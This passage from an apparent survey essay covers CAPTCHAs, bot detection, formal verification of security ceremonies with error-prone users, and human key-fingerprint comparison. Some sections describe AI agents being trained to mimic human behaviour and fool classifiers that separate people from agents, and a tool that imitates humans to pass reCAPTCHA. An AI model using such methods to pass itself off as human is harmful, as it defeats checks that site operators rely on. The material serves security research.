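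Wang and colleagues give a price of 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle, again taken from the earlier studies. That may be too high, but a lower price would only make the attack easier. At these rates, the puzzles for 10,000 new accounts cost between $50 and $200. Canetti and colleagues, in their scheme for protecting files on a laptop, treated 10,000 solved puzzles as a safe upper limit in most settings. Even solving all million puzzles on their disk would cost at most $20,000, which an attacker might well pay if the files were valuable enough.

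Hired people also cost less than GPT-5, the model that Wang and colleagues studied most closely. GPT-5 cost up to ten cents per success on the CAPTCHA types it handled well, and ten to a hundred times more on the hard ones. Websites were already open to automated abuse before programs improved, because anyone willing to spend a cent or two per account could get past the CAPTCHA. The assumption that labour is scarce was false for such attackers.

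### Did the breaks solve useful problems?

Von Ahn and colleagues predicted that anyone who broke a CAPTCHA would also solve a useful AI problem. The Vicarious result fits that prediction fairly well. The model needed much less training data than competing models and handled small changes in letter spacing better, so it had learned something about reading, not only about one site's puzzles. But while its designers published the work in *Science*, they advised websites to find another way to block bots.

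Most later evidence fits the assumption less well. General-purpose models now read distorted text perfectly, an ability that arrived along with many other visual skills. The AI problem was solved, as predicted, but the incentive to break CAPTCHAs contributed little. Some of the gains from research aimed at CAPTCHAs were narrow. Much of the improvement in *CaptchaArena* came from learning to press "submit". *MCA-Bench* uses a separate solver for each puzzle type, and such a solver need not be good at anything else.

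A puzzle may also have a shortcut that requires no intelligence. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a script that found the correct answer in 0.006 seconds. An AI solver that received this answer overrode it, and its score dropped by 20 points. If a short script can solve a puzzle, the underlying problem was not hard, and solving it does not advance AI.

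AI benefited more clearly from the people who passed. Companies used scans of old books and street photographs as puzzles, and users' answers became transcriptions and labels. CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA* points out the irony that these labels helped to train the systems that CAPTCHAs now have to keep out. Honest visitors did much of the useful work that von Ahn and colleagues had expected from attackers, and this helped to weaken the assumption.

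### What websites rely on instead

Many websites now judge visitors mainly by their behaviour and history. Services such as reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare Turnstile estimate how trustworthy a visitor is and often show no puzzle. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026) lists the signals that such products combine, including the browser's technical characteristics, stored cookies, visit frequency, and mouse and keyboard patterns.

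Behavioural scoring replaces the hard AI problem with the assumption that an attacker can't easily make his traffic look like an ordinary person's. No reduction supports this assumption. The scoring also works best if attackers don't know how the service weighs the signals, so it lacks the openness required of a CAPTCHA. Honest users have to look ordinary as well, which is harder for someone who deletes her cookies or controls the computer without a mouse. The assumption is already in doubt. In 2026, according to Rambler's summary, researchers tested a tool that imitates human habits in reCAPTCHA v2. When the service detected the imitation, the tool solved the photo puzzle that appeared next.

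Device attestation relies on hardware. Since April 2026, Google has been testing a version of reCAPTCHA that asks some suspicious visitors to scan a QR code with a smartphone. As CommentCaMarche explains, the phone then proves to Google's or Apple's servers that it is genuine. Google says it aims to make automated fraud unprofitable, so the new assumption is that genuine phones are expensive to acquire and hard to fake. This is easier to check than a claim about the future of AI, because phones have prices. But a genuine phone doesn't prove that a person is using it, and one person can scan codes for many scripts unless the service limits each device. People without a suitable phone can't pass the test.

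A personhood credential would establish directly that a user is a person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has no credential yet and gives her a digital token. With suitable cryptography, she can show a website that she holds one without revealing who she is. The site can then allow one account per credential, which is closer to what Bob wanted than a visual puzzle is. He has to assume that the issuer never gives anyone two credentials or issues one to a fictitious person, and that holders don't rent theirs out. The second assumption can fail because the people hired to solve CAPTCHAs could also be paid to lend their credentials. Credentials are still safer than CAPTCHAs in one respect, since a hired solver can pass thousands of puzzles on one site but could lend her credential there only once.

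Some companies no longer want to block visitors just for being programs. Browserbase, which provides browsers for AI agents, is promoting a scheme with Cloudflare called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent presents a signed statement of its identity. According to @IT, the company argues that websites should check whether a visitor is trustworthy, not whether it is human. Browserbase has a commercial interest in this, but many agents now book trips or fill in forms for real customers, and a perfect CAPTCHA would block them along with the spammers. For a site that wants their business, the human assumption becomes irrelevant, and the site depends on the signer to answer for what its agents do.

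### Raising costs and watching the process

Defenders of CAPTCHAs can reply that a test only has to make abuse more expensive than it is worth, even if some programs pass. Models also still get stuck. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) passes on a report about a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. The model was asked to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired. The transcript shows that a time limit can stop a program that might eventually have reached the answer, though one transcript doesn't establish a failure rate.

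Liu and colleagues conclude that attacking their puzzles would be ruinously expensive whatever the attacker's computing budget. They spent $3,122 running GPT-5.2, whose scores correspond to eight successes in 135 attempts, or about $390 per success. However, Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 of 519 puzzles for $6.50, or 46 cents per success. An attacker would choose the cheaper model if the site allowed about 36 failures for each success. More likely, he would hire a person, who can solve nearly all of these puzzles. Making a puzzle harder for programs therefore can't raise the attacker's cost much above the price of human labour.

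CAPTCHAs also take honest visitors' time. At a wage of $15 an hour, 31 seconds is worth about 13 cents, several times the reported price of a solved puzzle. CAPTCHAs can still be worthwhile, because a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per account will go elsewhere, and a site can reserve the puzzles for suspicious traffic. But the assumption is now about the attacker's profit, so it may hold for comment spam and fail for concert tickets even when the puzzle is the same.

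Another defence is to examine how visitors solve a task as well as whether they succeed. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and collected 150 runs from three AI agents. On two CAPTCHA tasks, the agents did as well as the people but clicked the tiles in a different order. Across the 13 tasks where scores matched, a classifier that used such details reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for one that used only the scores. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

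An AUC of 0.88 is useful but limited. If the classifier's scores for people and agents follow bell curves of equal width, a site that rejected 5% of people on one task would catch only about half the agents. Combining several tasks should catch more. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company whose name suggests a commercial interest in the result, but they also ran the experiment most likely to undermine it.

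In that experiment they trained models to imitate people on three text-based tasks. A classifier had mistaken commercial agents without this training for people in at most 20% of runs. When they trained models directly on the behaviour the classifier measured, the share rose to 66% on average and 90.5% for the largest model. It fell to 39% when the classifier used other features of the same task, and to 20% when the model faced a different task. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually so that attackers don't know what to imitate. Before using a new task to turn anyone away, a site would need measurements of how people do it, including people who move, see or think in unusual ways.

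## Automated verification with users who make mistakes

Mental login protocols and CAPTCHAs depend on what people are able to do, while most other systems depend on Alice following instructions. She has to type her password into the right device, copy a code from her phone and approve only the payments she meant to make. An infected computer, or a caller who claims to work for her bank, may get her to do something else. Researchers have used automated tools to find which departures from the instructions allow an attack to succeed and which simple rules would prevent it.

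### Proofs that a computer can find

The proof for the challenge-response login gave a number for Eve's chance of success. Symbolic verification gives up that number so that a computer can do most of the proving. As Dax (2025) explains in a doctoral thesis, the symbolic model represents strings of bits as terms and cryptographic operations as function symbols. For example, $senc(m, k)$ stands for the message $m$ encrypted with the key $k$, and the equation $sdec(senc(m, k), k) = m$ defines decryption. Cryptography in this model is perfect, so someone without $k$ learns nothing about $m$ from $senc(m, k)$. Eve can't guess a key or even a six-digit code from a text message, because the model represents both as fresh symbols that she has never seen.

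In the usual model, named after Dolev and Yao, an adversary called Eve controls the network. She can read, block and alter messages, and she can send any term that she can build from the terms she knows. Some channels have more protection. On an authentic channel, Eve can read a message but can't change it or its sender. On a confidential channel, she can't read messages but can send her own under a false name. A secure channel is both authentic and confidential.

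Most of the researchers discussed here used Tamarin, a tool that represents the state of a system as a collection of facts, such as "the server is waiting for a reply" or "Eve knows $m$". Rules determine which facts can replace others, and each step adds an entry to a record called a trace. A security property is a statement about every possible trace, for example that whenever the server accepts a payment from Alice, she sent it earlier. Tamarin tries to prove the statement for any number of simultaneous sessions or to find a trace that contradicts it. Such a trace is an attack that an analyst can read step by step. Sometimes the tool runs indefinitely without doing either.

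### From protocols to ceremonies

Protocol designers traditionally treated whatever happened outside the computers as "out-of-band", meaning they assumed it went well. In 2007 Carl Ellison developed an idea of Walker's and proposed analysing the whole ceremony, including the people, and treating speech, screens and keyboards as communication channels like any other. Schläpfer (2016), in *Secure End-to-End Communication in Remote Internet Voting*, summarises the requirement as "nothing is out-of-band". Ellison also pointed out that people, like computers, have an internal state and exchange messages, but cannot be programmed. Designers have to learn how people behave by observing them.

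Basin and colleagues took a different route in 2016, with what they describe as the first formal model of human error in security protocols. They define an error as any deviation from the person's role in the protocol, whatever its cause. A slip, a misunderstanding and a successful deception therefore all count in the same way. They model three types of user:

- The infallible human follows every step, like the honest user in most earlier analyses.
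- The untrained human doesn't know the protocol and may do anything anyone tells her. In Tamarin, she is a database of labelled items, such as "password". At any time, anyone can ask her for an item or give her a new one, so no protocol can keep secret anything she knows.
- The rule-based human is an untrained human who never breaks certain fixed rules. Tamarin ignores every trace in which she breaks one.

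The analysis covers one user at a time. Everyone else on the network is untrained, so the attacker can trick any number of them into helping.

Basin and colleagues wrote four rules for their case studies:

| Rule | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NoTell | Never sends a certain kind of information to anyone | Keeps a private key secret |
| NoTellExcept | Sends it only to one recipient, over a channel that Eve can't read | Enters her password only on her own device |
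| NoGet | Rejects a certain kind of information from anyone | Ignores links to software updates |
| ICompare | Compares what she reads with what she already knows, and ignores the message if they differ | Checks a payment on a display against her own note |

Each rule always applies, and users can follow it without knowing the protocol. A bank can tell its customers never to reveal their password, but it can't expect them to learn every step of a login.

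### MP-Auth, step by step

Mannan and van Oorschot designed MP-Auth for logging in through a computer that may be infected. Alice has a personal device, such as a phone, which already holds the public key of Bob, the bank's server. Basin and colleagues assume that the device is free of malware and that only Alice can use it, while Eve controls the computer. Login works as follows:

1. Alice tells the computer which server she wants, and the computer contacts Bob.
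2. Bob sends his name and a fresh random value $r_S$, which the computer passes to the device.
3. The device displays Bob's name. Alice checks it, then enters her user name and password on the device.
4. The device picks its own random value $r_D$ and encrypts it with Bob's public key. It also derives a session key from $r_S$ and $r_D$ and uses it to encrypt the user name and password. The computer forwards everything to Bob.
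5. Bob recovers $r_D$, derives the same session key and checks the password. He sends back a value computed from $r_D$, which shows the device that it has reached the real Bob, and the device displays "success".

The password passes through the computer only in encrypted form. If Alice is infallible, Tamarin proves that whenever Bob accepts the login, both she and her device have taken part in it. If she is untrained, Tamarin finds an attack in which the computer prompts her for her password on its own screen and she types it in. Eve can then choose $r_D$ herself and compute everything Bob expects without using the device. With NoTellExcept, Alice enters her password only on her device, and the proof holds again whatever other mistakes she makes.

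A secure login does not protect Alice's payments, because Eve still controls the computer and can send her own orders. MP-Auth therefore has a second part for approving transactions. Alice types a payment into the computer, which sends it to Bob. Bob encrypts the details with the session key and sends them to Alice's device, which displays them. If she presses OK, the device sends Bob a confirmation tied to those details.

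Basin and colleagues assume here that Alice obeyed the password rule during login. Even so, Eve can order a payment to herself. The device displays it correctly, but an untrained Alice presses OK without reading it. No combination of the four rules prevents this attack while still letting Alice make payments. ICompare applies only when she reads something, so it does not stop her from pressing OK without reading. Forbidding her to send "OK" would block all her own payments as well as Eve's. Alice would need a rule such as "press OK only after you have seen your own payment", which is specific to one step of one protocol rather than a general guideline.

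Basin and colleagues changed the protocol instead. The device now displays a fresh verification code next to the payment details, and Alice has to type the code where she used to press OK. An untrained Alice is no safer, since she can copy the code and ignore the details. But Tamarin proves that if she follows ICompare, Bob accepts only payments she sent.

This result depends on how the ICompare rule treats attention. The rule describes a user who checks every payment she reads but may not look at the display at all, and the code forces her to look. A user who looks only at the code gets no benefit. The value of the redesign therefore depends on how often people compare the payment details. Basin and colleagues expect some people to do so and others not to, but don't estimate how many.

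### Six ways to log in with a phone

Basin and colleagues then compared MP-Auth with five other phone-based protocols. They checked three properties, again with Eve in control of the computer:

- Entity authentication: whenever Bob accepts Alice, she did something between the start of his session and that moment.
- Device authentication: whenever Bob accepts Alice, her device did something in that period.
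- Message authentication: whenever Bob accepts a message as Alice's, she sent that message at some earlier time.

The table shows the least reliable user for whom each property holds. MP-Auth and a variant of Cronto already had steps for approving a transaction. Basin and colleagues added a message to the other protocols except Sound-Proof, for which they showed that no such addition could work.

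| Protocol | What Alice does | Entity | Device | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTP over SMS | Types a one-time password from a text message | Untrained | Untrained | Follows ICompare |
| Google 2-Step | Types her password and a code from a text message | Untrained | Untrained | Follows ICompare |
| Cronto | Scans an image with her phone, then types her password and the code that the phone displays | Untrained | Untrained | Follows ICompare |
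| MP-Auth | Types her password on her device | Follows NoTellExcept | Follows NoTellExcept | Infallible with an OK button; follows ICompare with a verification code |
| Phoolproof | Chooses the server on her phone and types her password on the computer | Fails for everyone | Untrained | Untrained |
| Sound-Proof | Types her password on the computer, while the phone and the computer compare background noise | Fails for everyone | Untrained | Impossible |

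SMS codes provide entity authentication even for a user who does whatever she is told, but this property requires only that the user was recently active. Suppose Eve starts a login in Alice's name, phones her, claims to be from the bank's fraud department and asks for the code that has just arrived. Alice reads it out, Eve types it in, and Bob accepts. Entity authentication holds because Alice took part after Bob's session began, even though Eve is now in Alice's account. The analysis also assumes that only Alice can read the text message, so it doesn't cover an adversary who intercepts it.

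Phoolproof and Sound-Proof both fail entity authentication because of timing. With Sound-Proof, Alice types her password before Bob does anything, and the phone and the computer finish the login without her. With Phoolproof, Eve can record the password on the infected computer and replay it later, so Alice need not be active during Bob's session. Her phone still has to sign Bob's challenge with a key that she doesn't know and so can't read out. A code that Alice can give to a stranger therefore ranks above this key on entity authentication.

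Message authentication is closer to what a bank needs, and Phoolproof is the only protocol that provides it for an untrained user. In the version with an added message, Alice enters the payment on her phone, which signs it together with Bob's challenge. Eve can't alter the payment without invalidating the signature, so Alice has nothing to compare. In the other protocols, Alice enters the payment on the infected computer and must notice if the details that come back are wrong. With Sound-Proof she can't check them, because she never reads or enters anything on her phone. Bonneau and colleagues had earlier rated Phoolproof and Cronto the same in every security category.

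The proof for Phoolproof rules out altered payments, but not payments that Alice makes because someone lied to her. By definition, message authentication holds if Alice sent the message, whatever her reason. If Eve persuades her to enter Eve's account number on the phone, the property still holds because Alice did send that payment.

### Limits of the model

A proof for an untrained user requires no data on how people behave, because it covers every action the model allows the user to take. If the user is rule-based, the proof depends on an assumption about behavior, but one that can be stated in a sentence or two and that researchers could test. Both are clear improvements on assuming that everyone follows the protocol.

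But the model contains no probabilities. A mistake that one user in a million makes counts as much as one that most people make every day, so Tamarin can show that an attack is possible but not whether it is likely. A bank choosing between two imperfect protocols needs to know how often each would fail.

The modelled user also has a better memory than a real one. She can't encrypt anything in her head, but she never forgets anything and, unlike Blum and Vempala's user, can keep any amount of information in mind at once.

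Basin and colleagues also assume that the user never misapplies a rule, though real users can break a rule they intend to follow. In the model, a user who follows NoTellExcept always recognises her password as a password and her device as her own, so she can't fall for a convincing copy of the device. In the payment example, she has the correct details in front of her and doesn't misread them.

Basin and colleagues acknowledge that most people fit neither of their two approaches. Someone may know most of a protocol, rely on general rules for the rest and occasionally make mistakes in both. A combined model would be more realistic, but the tool would have to check far more possible behaviours.

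### Adding threats to an honest user

An analyst can also start with a user who does everything right and add particular kinds of misbehaviour. Schläpfer did this in his thesis by turning a list of failure modes into rules for human error. Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann extended the approach to deliberate threats in *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (2022). They studied the machines in Danish supermarkets that take back empty bottles and cans and print a voucher that the customer exchanges for cash at the till. *A Security Analysis of the Danish Deposit Return System*, an earlier study by Garbacz, Giustolisi and colleagues, had combined observation of these systems with automated analysis.

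Besides the honest customer, Bella and colleagues model four threats. A chatty person reveals information, and a cocky person gives away objects. A receipt forger uses information about a voucher to print it, and an object forger does the same for containers. The cocky person makes a kind of mistake that Basin and colleagues' untrained user does not, since she may reveal all her secrets but never gives anyone her phone.

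Four threats can occur in 16 combinations, from none to all four. The combinations form a lattice in which each one lies above those it contains, so one Tamarin result can settle several cases. If a property fails when people are chatty and cocky, it also fails in the three larger combinations that include both threats. If it holds for such people, it also holds for people who are only chatty, only cocky or fully honest. Bella and colleagues use this to look for the largest combinations under which a property still holds. The next table uses their results to list the smallest combinations that break each property.

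| Whenever a cashier pays out on a voucher | Kvickly and Coop | Netto |
|---|---|---|
| A machine printed that voucher | Receipt forger with chatty or cocky | None |
| Someone returned a container for it | Receipt forger with chatty or cocky | None |
| The same customer returned the container | Cocky alone; chatty with receipt forger | Cocky alone; chatty with receipt forger |
| Someone bought the container | Either forger with chatty or cocky | Object forger with chatty or cocky |
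| The same customer bought the container | Cocky alone; chatty with either forger | Cocky alone; chatty with either forger |

The results differ between supermarkets because of the barcodes. At Kvickly and Coop, the barcode depends only on the voucher's value and the store or chain, so vouchers for the same amount from the same store have the same barcode. Anyone who learns one barcode can print more vouchers. Netto's barcodes come from a counter, so each is different. Not every failure in the table is a crime. For example, someone who gives her voucher to a friend is "cocky", and the friend receives money for a container that somebody else returned.

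Bella and colleagues had no access to the system's design, so they worked out the barcodes from vouchers they collected in the stores. Their observations suggested that the machines at Kvickly and Coop might not report vouchers to any server, but their analysis assumes that the machines do. They don't mention trying to cash a forged voucher, so the attack remains a prediction about the real tills.

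They also designed a replacement in which customers log in with a national digital identity and show the machine an electronic receipt for each container. The machine refunds them directly. Tamarin proves all five properties for this system, even when people pose all four threats. The proof assumes that the machines and the login service work correctly. If the login service went down, nobody could get a refund. Bella and colleagues also note that the new design could let the machines track what people drink.

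A modeller's starting point matters when the list of rules or errors is incomplete. Basin and colleagues start with a user who may do anything and add rules that exclude errors. If they leave out a rule that everyone follows, they may report attacks that would never work. Bella and colleagues start with an honest user and add threats, so if they overlook one, they may declare an insecure system secure. The second mistake is more dangerous because nobody will look for the missing attack. But starting with an honest user lets analysts study a specific mistake without assuming that people may also get everything else wrong.

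### Mistakes that the machine accepts

Sempreboni and Viganò built X-Men, a tool on top of Tamarin that generates mistakes automatically. It takes a ceremony and produces mutations, versions in which the person skips a step, adds one or sends the wrong message. It can then change the other participants' behavior to match. For example, if Alice skips a confirmation, X-Men can produce a version in which the server proceeds without it.

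These matching changes let the tool look for faults in the software as well as in the design. A correctly built server might stop when a confirmation is missing, but a carelessly built one might continue. An attack found on a mutated ceremony may therefore not work on the real system. Someone has to test whether that system accepts the mistake, and the attack trace can serve as a test case.

In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) applied the tool to a receptionist kiosk intended for the headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. An avatar run by a language model greets visitors. The visitor scans a QR code from her invitation, receives a link by email and clicks it to get a second QR code, which opens the turnstile. Quamara and Viganò added a fourth mutation, in which the visitor does things in the wrong order. They left out the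 adversary to see whether honest mistakes alone could let someone in improperly.

They describe three failures in detail:

- A visitor clicks a link from another booking. The turnstile may reject her, or the system may wrongly admit her if it doesn't check which booking the link belongs to.
- A visitor scans her first code again instead of clicking the link. The kiosk treats this as a valid step and sends another link.
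- A visitor with two bookings scans both codes and receives two links, which allow the kiosk to authenticate her twice.

The rest of the results are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its summary table lists 12 mutated ceremonies. Eight involve skipped steps, and the table reports a violated security goal in five of those. But according to the text, skipping a step leaves the ceremony incomplete and violates no goal. The table also reports an attack when a visitor shows the code for a different booking, although Tamarin found none according to the text. Quamara and Viganò still consider this case a weakness because the kiosk could admit someone on the wrong booking. They suggest checking the time of the visit against the appointment.

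Other ceremony studies have varied who or what goes wrong. Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues (2019), in *What Are the Threats?*, charted combinations of threats from different participants, one of which led them to a previously unknown vulnerability in a Danish mobile travel pass. Fila and Radomirovic (2024), in *Nothing is Out-of-Band*, developed a general framework for ceremonies. According to Quamara and Viganò, the framework can represent people who forget information or lose objects, which Basin and colleagues' model leaves out, but its treatment of such distractions is still preliminary.

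### Were the predictions tested on people?

None of the three main studies tested its rules, or the attacks it predicted, on users. Basin and colleagues cite laboratory work on phishing but ran no trial of their own. Bella and colleagues examined machines and vouchers but not how customers behave. Quamara and Viganò call their work a pilot study, but it had no participants. They see independence from empirical data as an advantage, because statistics on errors "may not offer definitive guarantees".

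That position is reasonable when the aim is to find attacks, since one possible mistake is enough to reveal a weakness. It is less convincing for a protocol that is secure only if users follow a rule, because the proof doesn't show how many users will follow it.

MP-Auth would be easy to test. Experimenters could give people the device, have the computer ask for the password on its own screen, and count how many people type it there. They could also replace some payments with false ones and have half the participants approve payments by pressing OK and the other half by typing a code. If both groups approved the same number of false payments, the code would have added work without making anyone safer.

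## Security checks that depend on a person noticing

The ICompare rule assumes that a user who compares a payment with her own note sees every difference. Device pairing and encrypted messaging often end with a similar step, where someone checks that two codes match. In experiments, the share of mismatches that people miss when asked to check (the miss rate) is usually far higher than the error probability in the proof.

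### How a short code can vouch for a long key

Suppose Alice wants to send a confidential document from her laptop to a printer in an airport lounge. The laptop needs the printer's public key, but Eve controls the wireless network and can substitute her own. One remedy is for each device to display a fingerprint, a digest of the key, so that Alice can check that they match. The fingerprint has to be long, because Eve could match a 20-bit one by generating about a million keys.

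In 2005 Vaudenay, in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings*, used the printer example to introduce a protocol that needs a much shorter code:

1. The printer picks a random string $R_A$ of $k$ bits. It sends its key with a commitment to the key and $R_A$. Nobody can read $R_A$ yet, and the printer can no longer change it.
2. The laptop replies with its own random string $R_B$.
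3. The printer opens the commitment and reveals $R_A$.
4. Each device adds the two strings bit by bit, modulo 2. The printer displays the result, called a short authenticated string, and Alice checks that it matches the laptop's.

Eve has to run one exchange with the printer and another with the laptop, and the two results must agree. If she finishes with the printer first, she knows its result, but the laptop picks $R_B$ only after it has received her commitment. If she commits to the laptop first, she has to send the printer a string before it reveals $R_A$. In both cases, she needs luck for the results to match. Vaudenay proves by reduction that an attacker with one attempt succeeds with probability at most $2^{-k} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for attacks on the commitment scheme. With 20 bits, that is about one in a million.

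If Eve can start $Q_A$ exchanges with one device and $Q_B$ with the other, the bound on her chance of success rises to roughly $Q_A Q_B \cdot 2^{-k}$. Vaudenay calculates that 15 bits, or a five-digit code, are enough for two parties who allow three attempts and accept a risk of 0.03%. Protecting one user in a network of a million, where each member may run the protocol a thousand times, takes 50 bits if the accepted risk is 0.1%.

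The model is still in use. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (2025) gives 20 bits as an example length and device pairing as an application. Automated verification usually assumes that the attacker can't guess, but Delaune, Kremer and Robin's *Formal verification of protocols based on short authenticated strings* (2017) proposed a symbolic model in which the attacker can guess short strings and produce collisions.

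Vaudenay's theorem assumes that, in the last step, Eve can't forge or alter the code on its way to the person who checks it, although she may delay or replay it. Alice can be fairly sure of this if she is standing in front of the printer. Vaudenay also suggests leaving the code on someone's voicemail, which is safe only if Eve can't imitate the speaker. The theorem also assumes that the comparison never fails.

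### Why more bits do not help

Suppose people overlook a share $\mu$ of mismatches. Eve then succeeds if the codes match by luck, or if they differ and nobody notices:

$$P = 2^{-k} + (1 - 2^{-k})\,\mu$$

The table applies this formula with $\mu = 5\%$, an illustrative rate, and leaves out $\varepsilon$.

| Length of code | Eve's chance if people never miss a mismatch | Eve's chance if they miss 5% |
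|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 5.09% |
| 15 bits | 1 in 32,768 | 5.003% |
| 20 bits | about 1 in a million | 5.0001% |
| 50 bits | about 1 in $10^{15}$ | 5.0000% |

Lengthening the code from 20 bits to 50 makes a lucky match a billion times less likely, but Eve's overall chance stays at 5%. A user who never missed anything would get the same protection from a code of between four and five bits. If Alice mistakes a mismatch for a glitch and starts again, Eve's chance rises to about 14% over three attempts, assuming that each miss is independent of the others.

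### Mismatches that an attacker can choose

Eve can't choose the code in Vaudenay's protocol, so a failed attack produces a code unrelated to the right one. With six random digits, only about one wrong code in 18,500 differs from the right one in only one digit. Anyone who reads even the first two or three digits will almost always see the mismatch, so the main danger is that the user doesn't look at the code.

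Fingerprints of long-lived keys give Eve more control. People print them on business cards or look them up days later, so the two devices can't exchange fresh random strings first. Eve can spend weeks generating keys and use the one whose fingerprint looks most like Bob's. Experiments on fingerprints therefore test near-matches as well as random mismatches.

Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, recruited 1,047 people online, showed them a business card next to a phone, and asked whether the key fingerprints on the two matched. Each participant made 46 comparisons, including four near-matches and two obvious mismatches. The near-matches shared 80 of 112 bits with the correct fingerprint, including the first and last 24, because people tend to look at the ends. Dechand and colleagues assume that computing such a near-match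 would cost an attacker between $610,000 and $16 billion.

These are the results for the 1,001 participants who spotted both obvious mismatches:

| Format | Near-matches missed | Identical pairs rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 10.4% | 0.5% | 10.0 s |
| Words from the PGP list | 8.8% | 0.5% | 11.2 s |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 8.5% | 2.6% | 8.9 s |
| Digits only | 6.3% | 0.3% | 9.5 s |
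| Words from the Peerio list | 5.7% | 0.4% | 7.3 s |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 1.5% | 10.7 s |

Hexadecimal was the usual format in security software, and people missed more attacks with it than with any other format tested. Another format used sentences that made little sense, such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer", but people missed fewer than a third as many attacks with it as with hexadecimal.

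A year later, attacks succeeded much more often in an experiment with 661 people by Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017), *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*. Between 6% and 72% of attacks succeeded, depending on the configuration. *Real humans, simulated attacks* (Cranor, 2017), a talk by one of the researchers, describes the set-up. Participants played an accountant who had to update 30 employees' social security numbers and compare fingerprints before each update. Only one of the 30 comparisons was an attack. Miss rates were similar for all the text formats. People compared pictures faster, but miss rates varied more between kinds of picture and were highest for drawings of unicorns.

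Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, studied the codes that Signal and WhatsApp display, which have 60 digits in twelve groups of five. Each of the 162 participants received codes of 20, 40 or 60 digits and compared 12 identical pairs, four random mismatches and four near-matches in which only one group differed. The next table compares the results with those from the other two experiments. Tan and colleagues' figure is taken from Turner and colleagues' paper.

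| Study | Digits | Mismatches per participant | Near-matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 20 | 8 of 20 pairs | 13.2% |
| Dechand and colleagues | 34 | 6 of 46 pairs | 6.3% |
| Turner and colleagues | 40 | 8 of 20 pairs | 30.9% |
| Tan and colleagues | 48 | 1 of 30 pairs | 35% |
| Turner and colleagues | 60 | 8 of 20 pairs | 43.5% |

Longer codes led to more misses in Turner and colleagues' experiment, but the 6.3% miss rate that Dechand and colleagues found doesn't fit this trend. Turner and colleagues suggest that the participants in the earlier study were unusually attentive. The near-matches in that study were probably also easier to spot, since roughly ten of the 34 digits (32 of the 112 bits) could differ, compared with at most five digits in Turner and colleagues' experiment. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attack.

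Turner and colleagues' 43.5% does not mean that Eve can fool nearly half of Signal's users today, because finding a close enough match takes too much computation. Half of the 60 digits come from Alice's own key, so Eve has to imitate only the 30 that come from Bob's. Matching all but one group of those would take about $2^{95}$ steps, some 50,000 times the $10^{24}$ that Blum and Vempala allow their adversaries. Turner and colleagues still conclude that the code offers about 96 bits of security instead of the intended 112.

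Shortening the fingerprint would help people but also Eve. With 20 digits, she has to match only ten and could find a perfect match in about 14 hours at a billion steps per second. Vaudenay's commitment avoids this dilemma because Eve can't search in advance. However, it requires both devices to be online at the same time.

There is little evidence on codes as short as the ones his protocol allows. In an experiment that Turner and colleagues cite, Kainda and colleagues tested six-digit codes on 30 people and found no missed attacks. If each person faced one attack, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

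### Careful readers and people who skim

An average miss rate can hide large differences between people, as Turner and colleagues' detailed results show. In the 60-digit group, 21 of 54 people caught all four near-matches and 17 caught none. If each person had missed each near-match independently at the group's average rate of 43.5%, only about two people would have missed all four. The 17 account for 68 of the group's 94 misses, and everyone else missed 17.6% of their near-matches.

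Asking the same person to check twice can catch a digit that a careful reader overlooked, but someone who reads only the first group of digits will make the same mistake again. A second person would be a better safeguard, provided that she doesn't rely on the first person's check.

Response times also suggest that people stop at the first difference they see. They rejected random mismatches in a little over three seconds, whatever the length of the code. Identical codes, which they had to read to the end, took a median of 5.7 seconds for 20 digits and 10.7 seconds for 60. Eye-tracking research that Turner and colleagues cite found that attention is highest at the start of a string and then declines. Eve would therefore put the difference where people are least likely to look, and Turner and colleagues placed it just after the middle.

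The published miss rates also leave out the least attentive participants. Turner and colleagues excluded 22 of the 184 participants who finished (12%) for accepting at least one of four completely different pairs as a match. Dechand and colleagues excluded 46 of 1,047 (4.4%) for missing at least one of two obvious mismatches. Some of these people were probably clicking through to collect their pay, so excluding them makes sense in a study of which format is easiest to read. But real users also click through, so a security claim has to include them.

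These exclusions are the best available measurement for protocols like Vaudenay's, in which the mismatch is random. Neither paper reports the exact rate, but the exclusions imply that people missed between 2.2% and 4.4% of obvious mismatches in Dechand and colleagues' experiment and between 3% and 12% in Turner and colleagues'. The 5% in the earlier calculation is therefore a realistic order of magnitude, though people might miss fewer mismatches with shorter codes.

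### Outside the laboratory

Laboratory subjects may behave differently from people using their own phones. Cranor warns that participants who know they are doing a security task may be more alert than usual. In a preliminary study, Dechand and colleagues varied how often attacks appeared and found that people who saw many detected a much larger share. Most people will never meet an attack on their messages, so they get no such practice, which adds to the difference between the laboratory and real use. On the other hand, a paid participant loses nothing by missing a simulated attack, while a journalist protecting a source might read every digit.

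All three fingerprint experiments told people to compare the codes. Dechand and colleagues state that they did not test whether anyone would do so unprompted, and another 931 people started their task but gave up early. In real use, checking seems rare. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, shows a fingerprint the first time a user connects to a server. Turner and colleagues recount that Peter Gutmann asked two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users whether anyone had ever verified a fingerprint through a separate channel. Staff could not recall or find any case. Their memories and records may have been incomplete, but regular checking would have left some trace.

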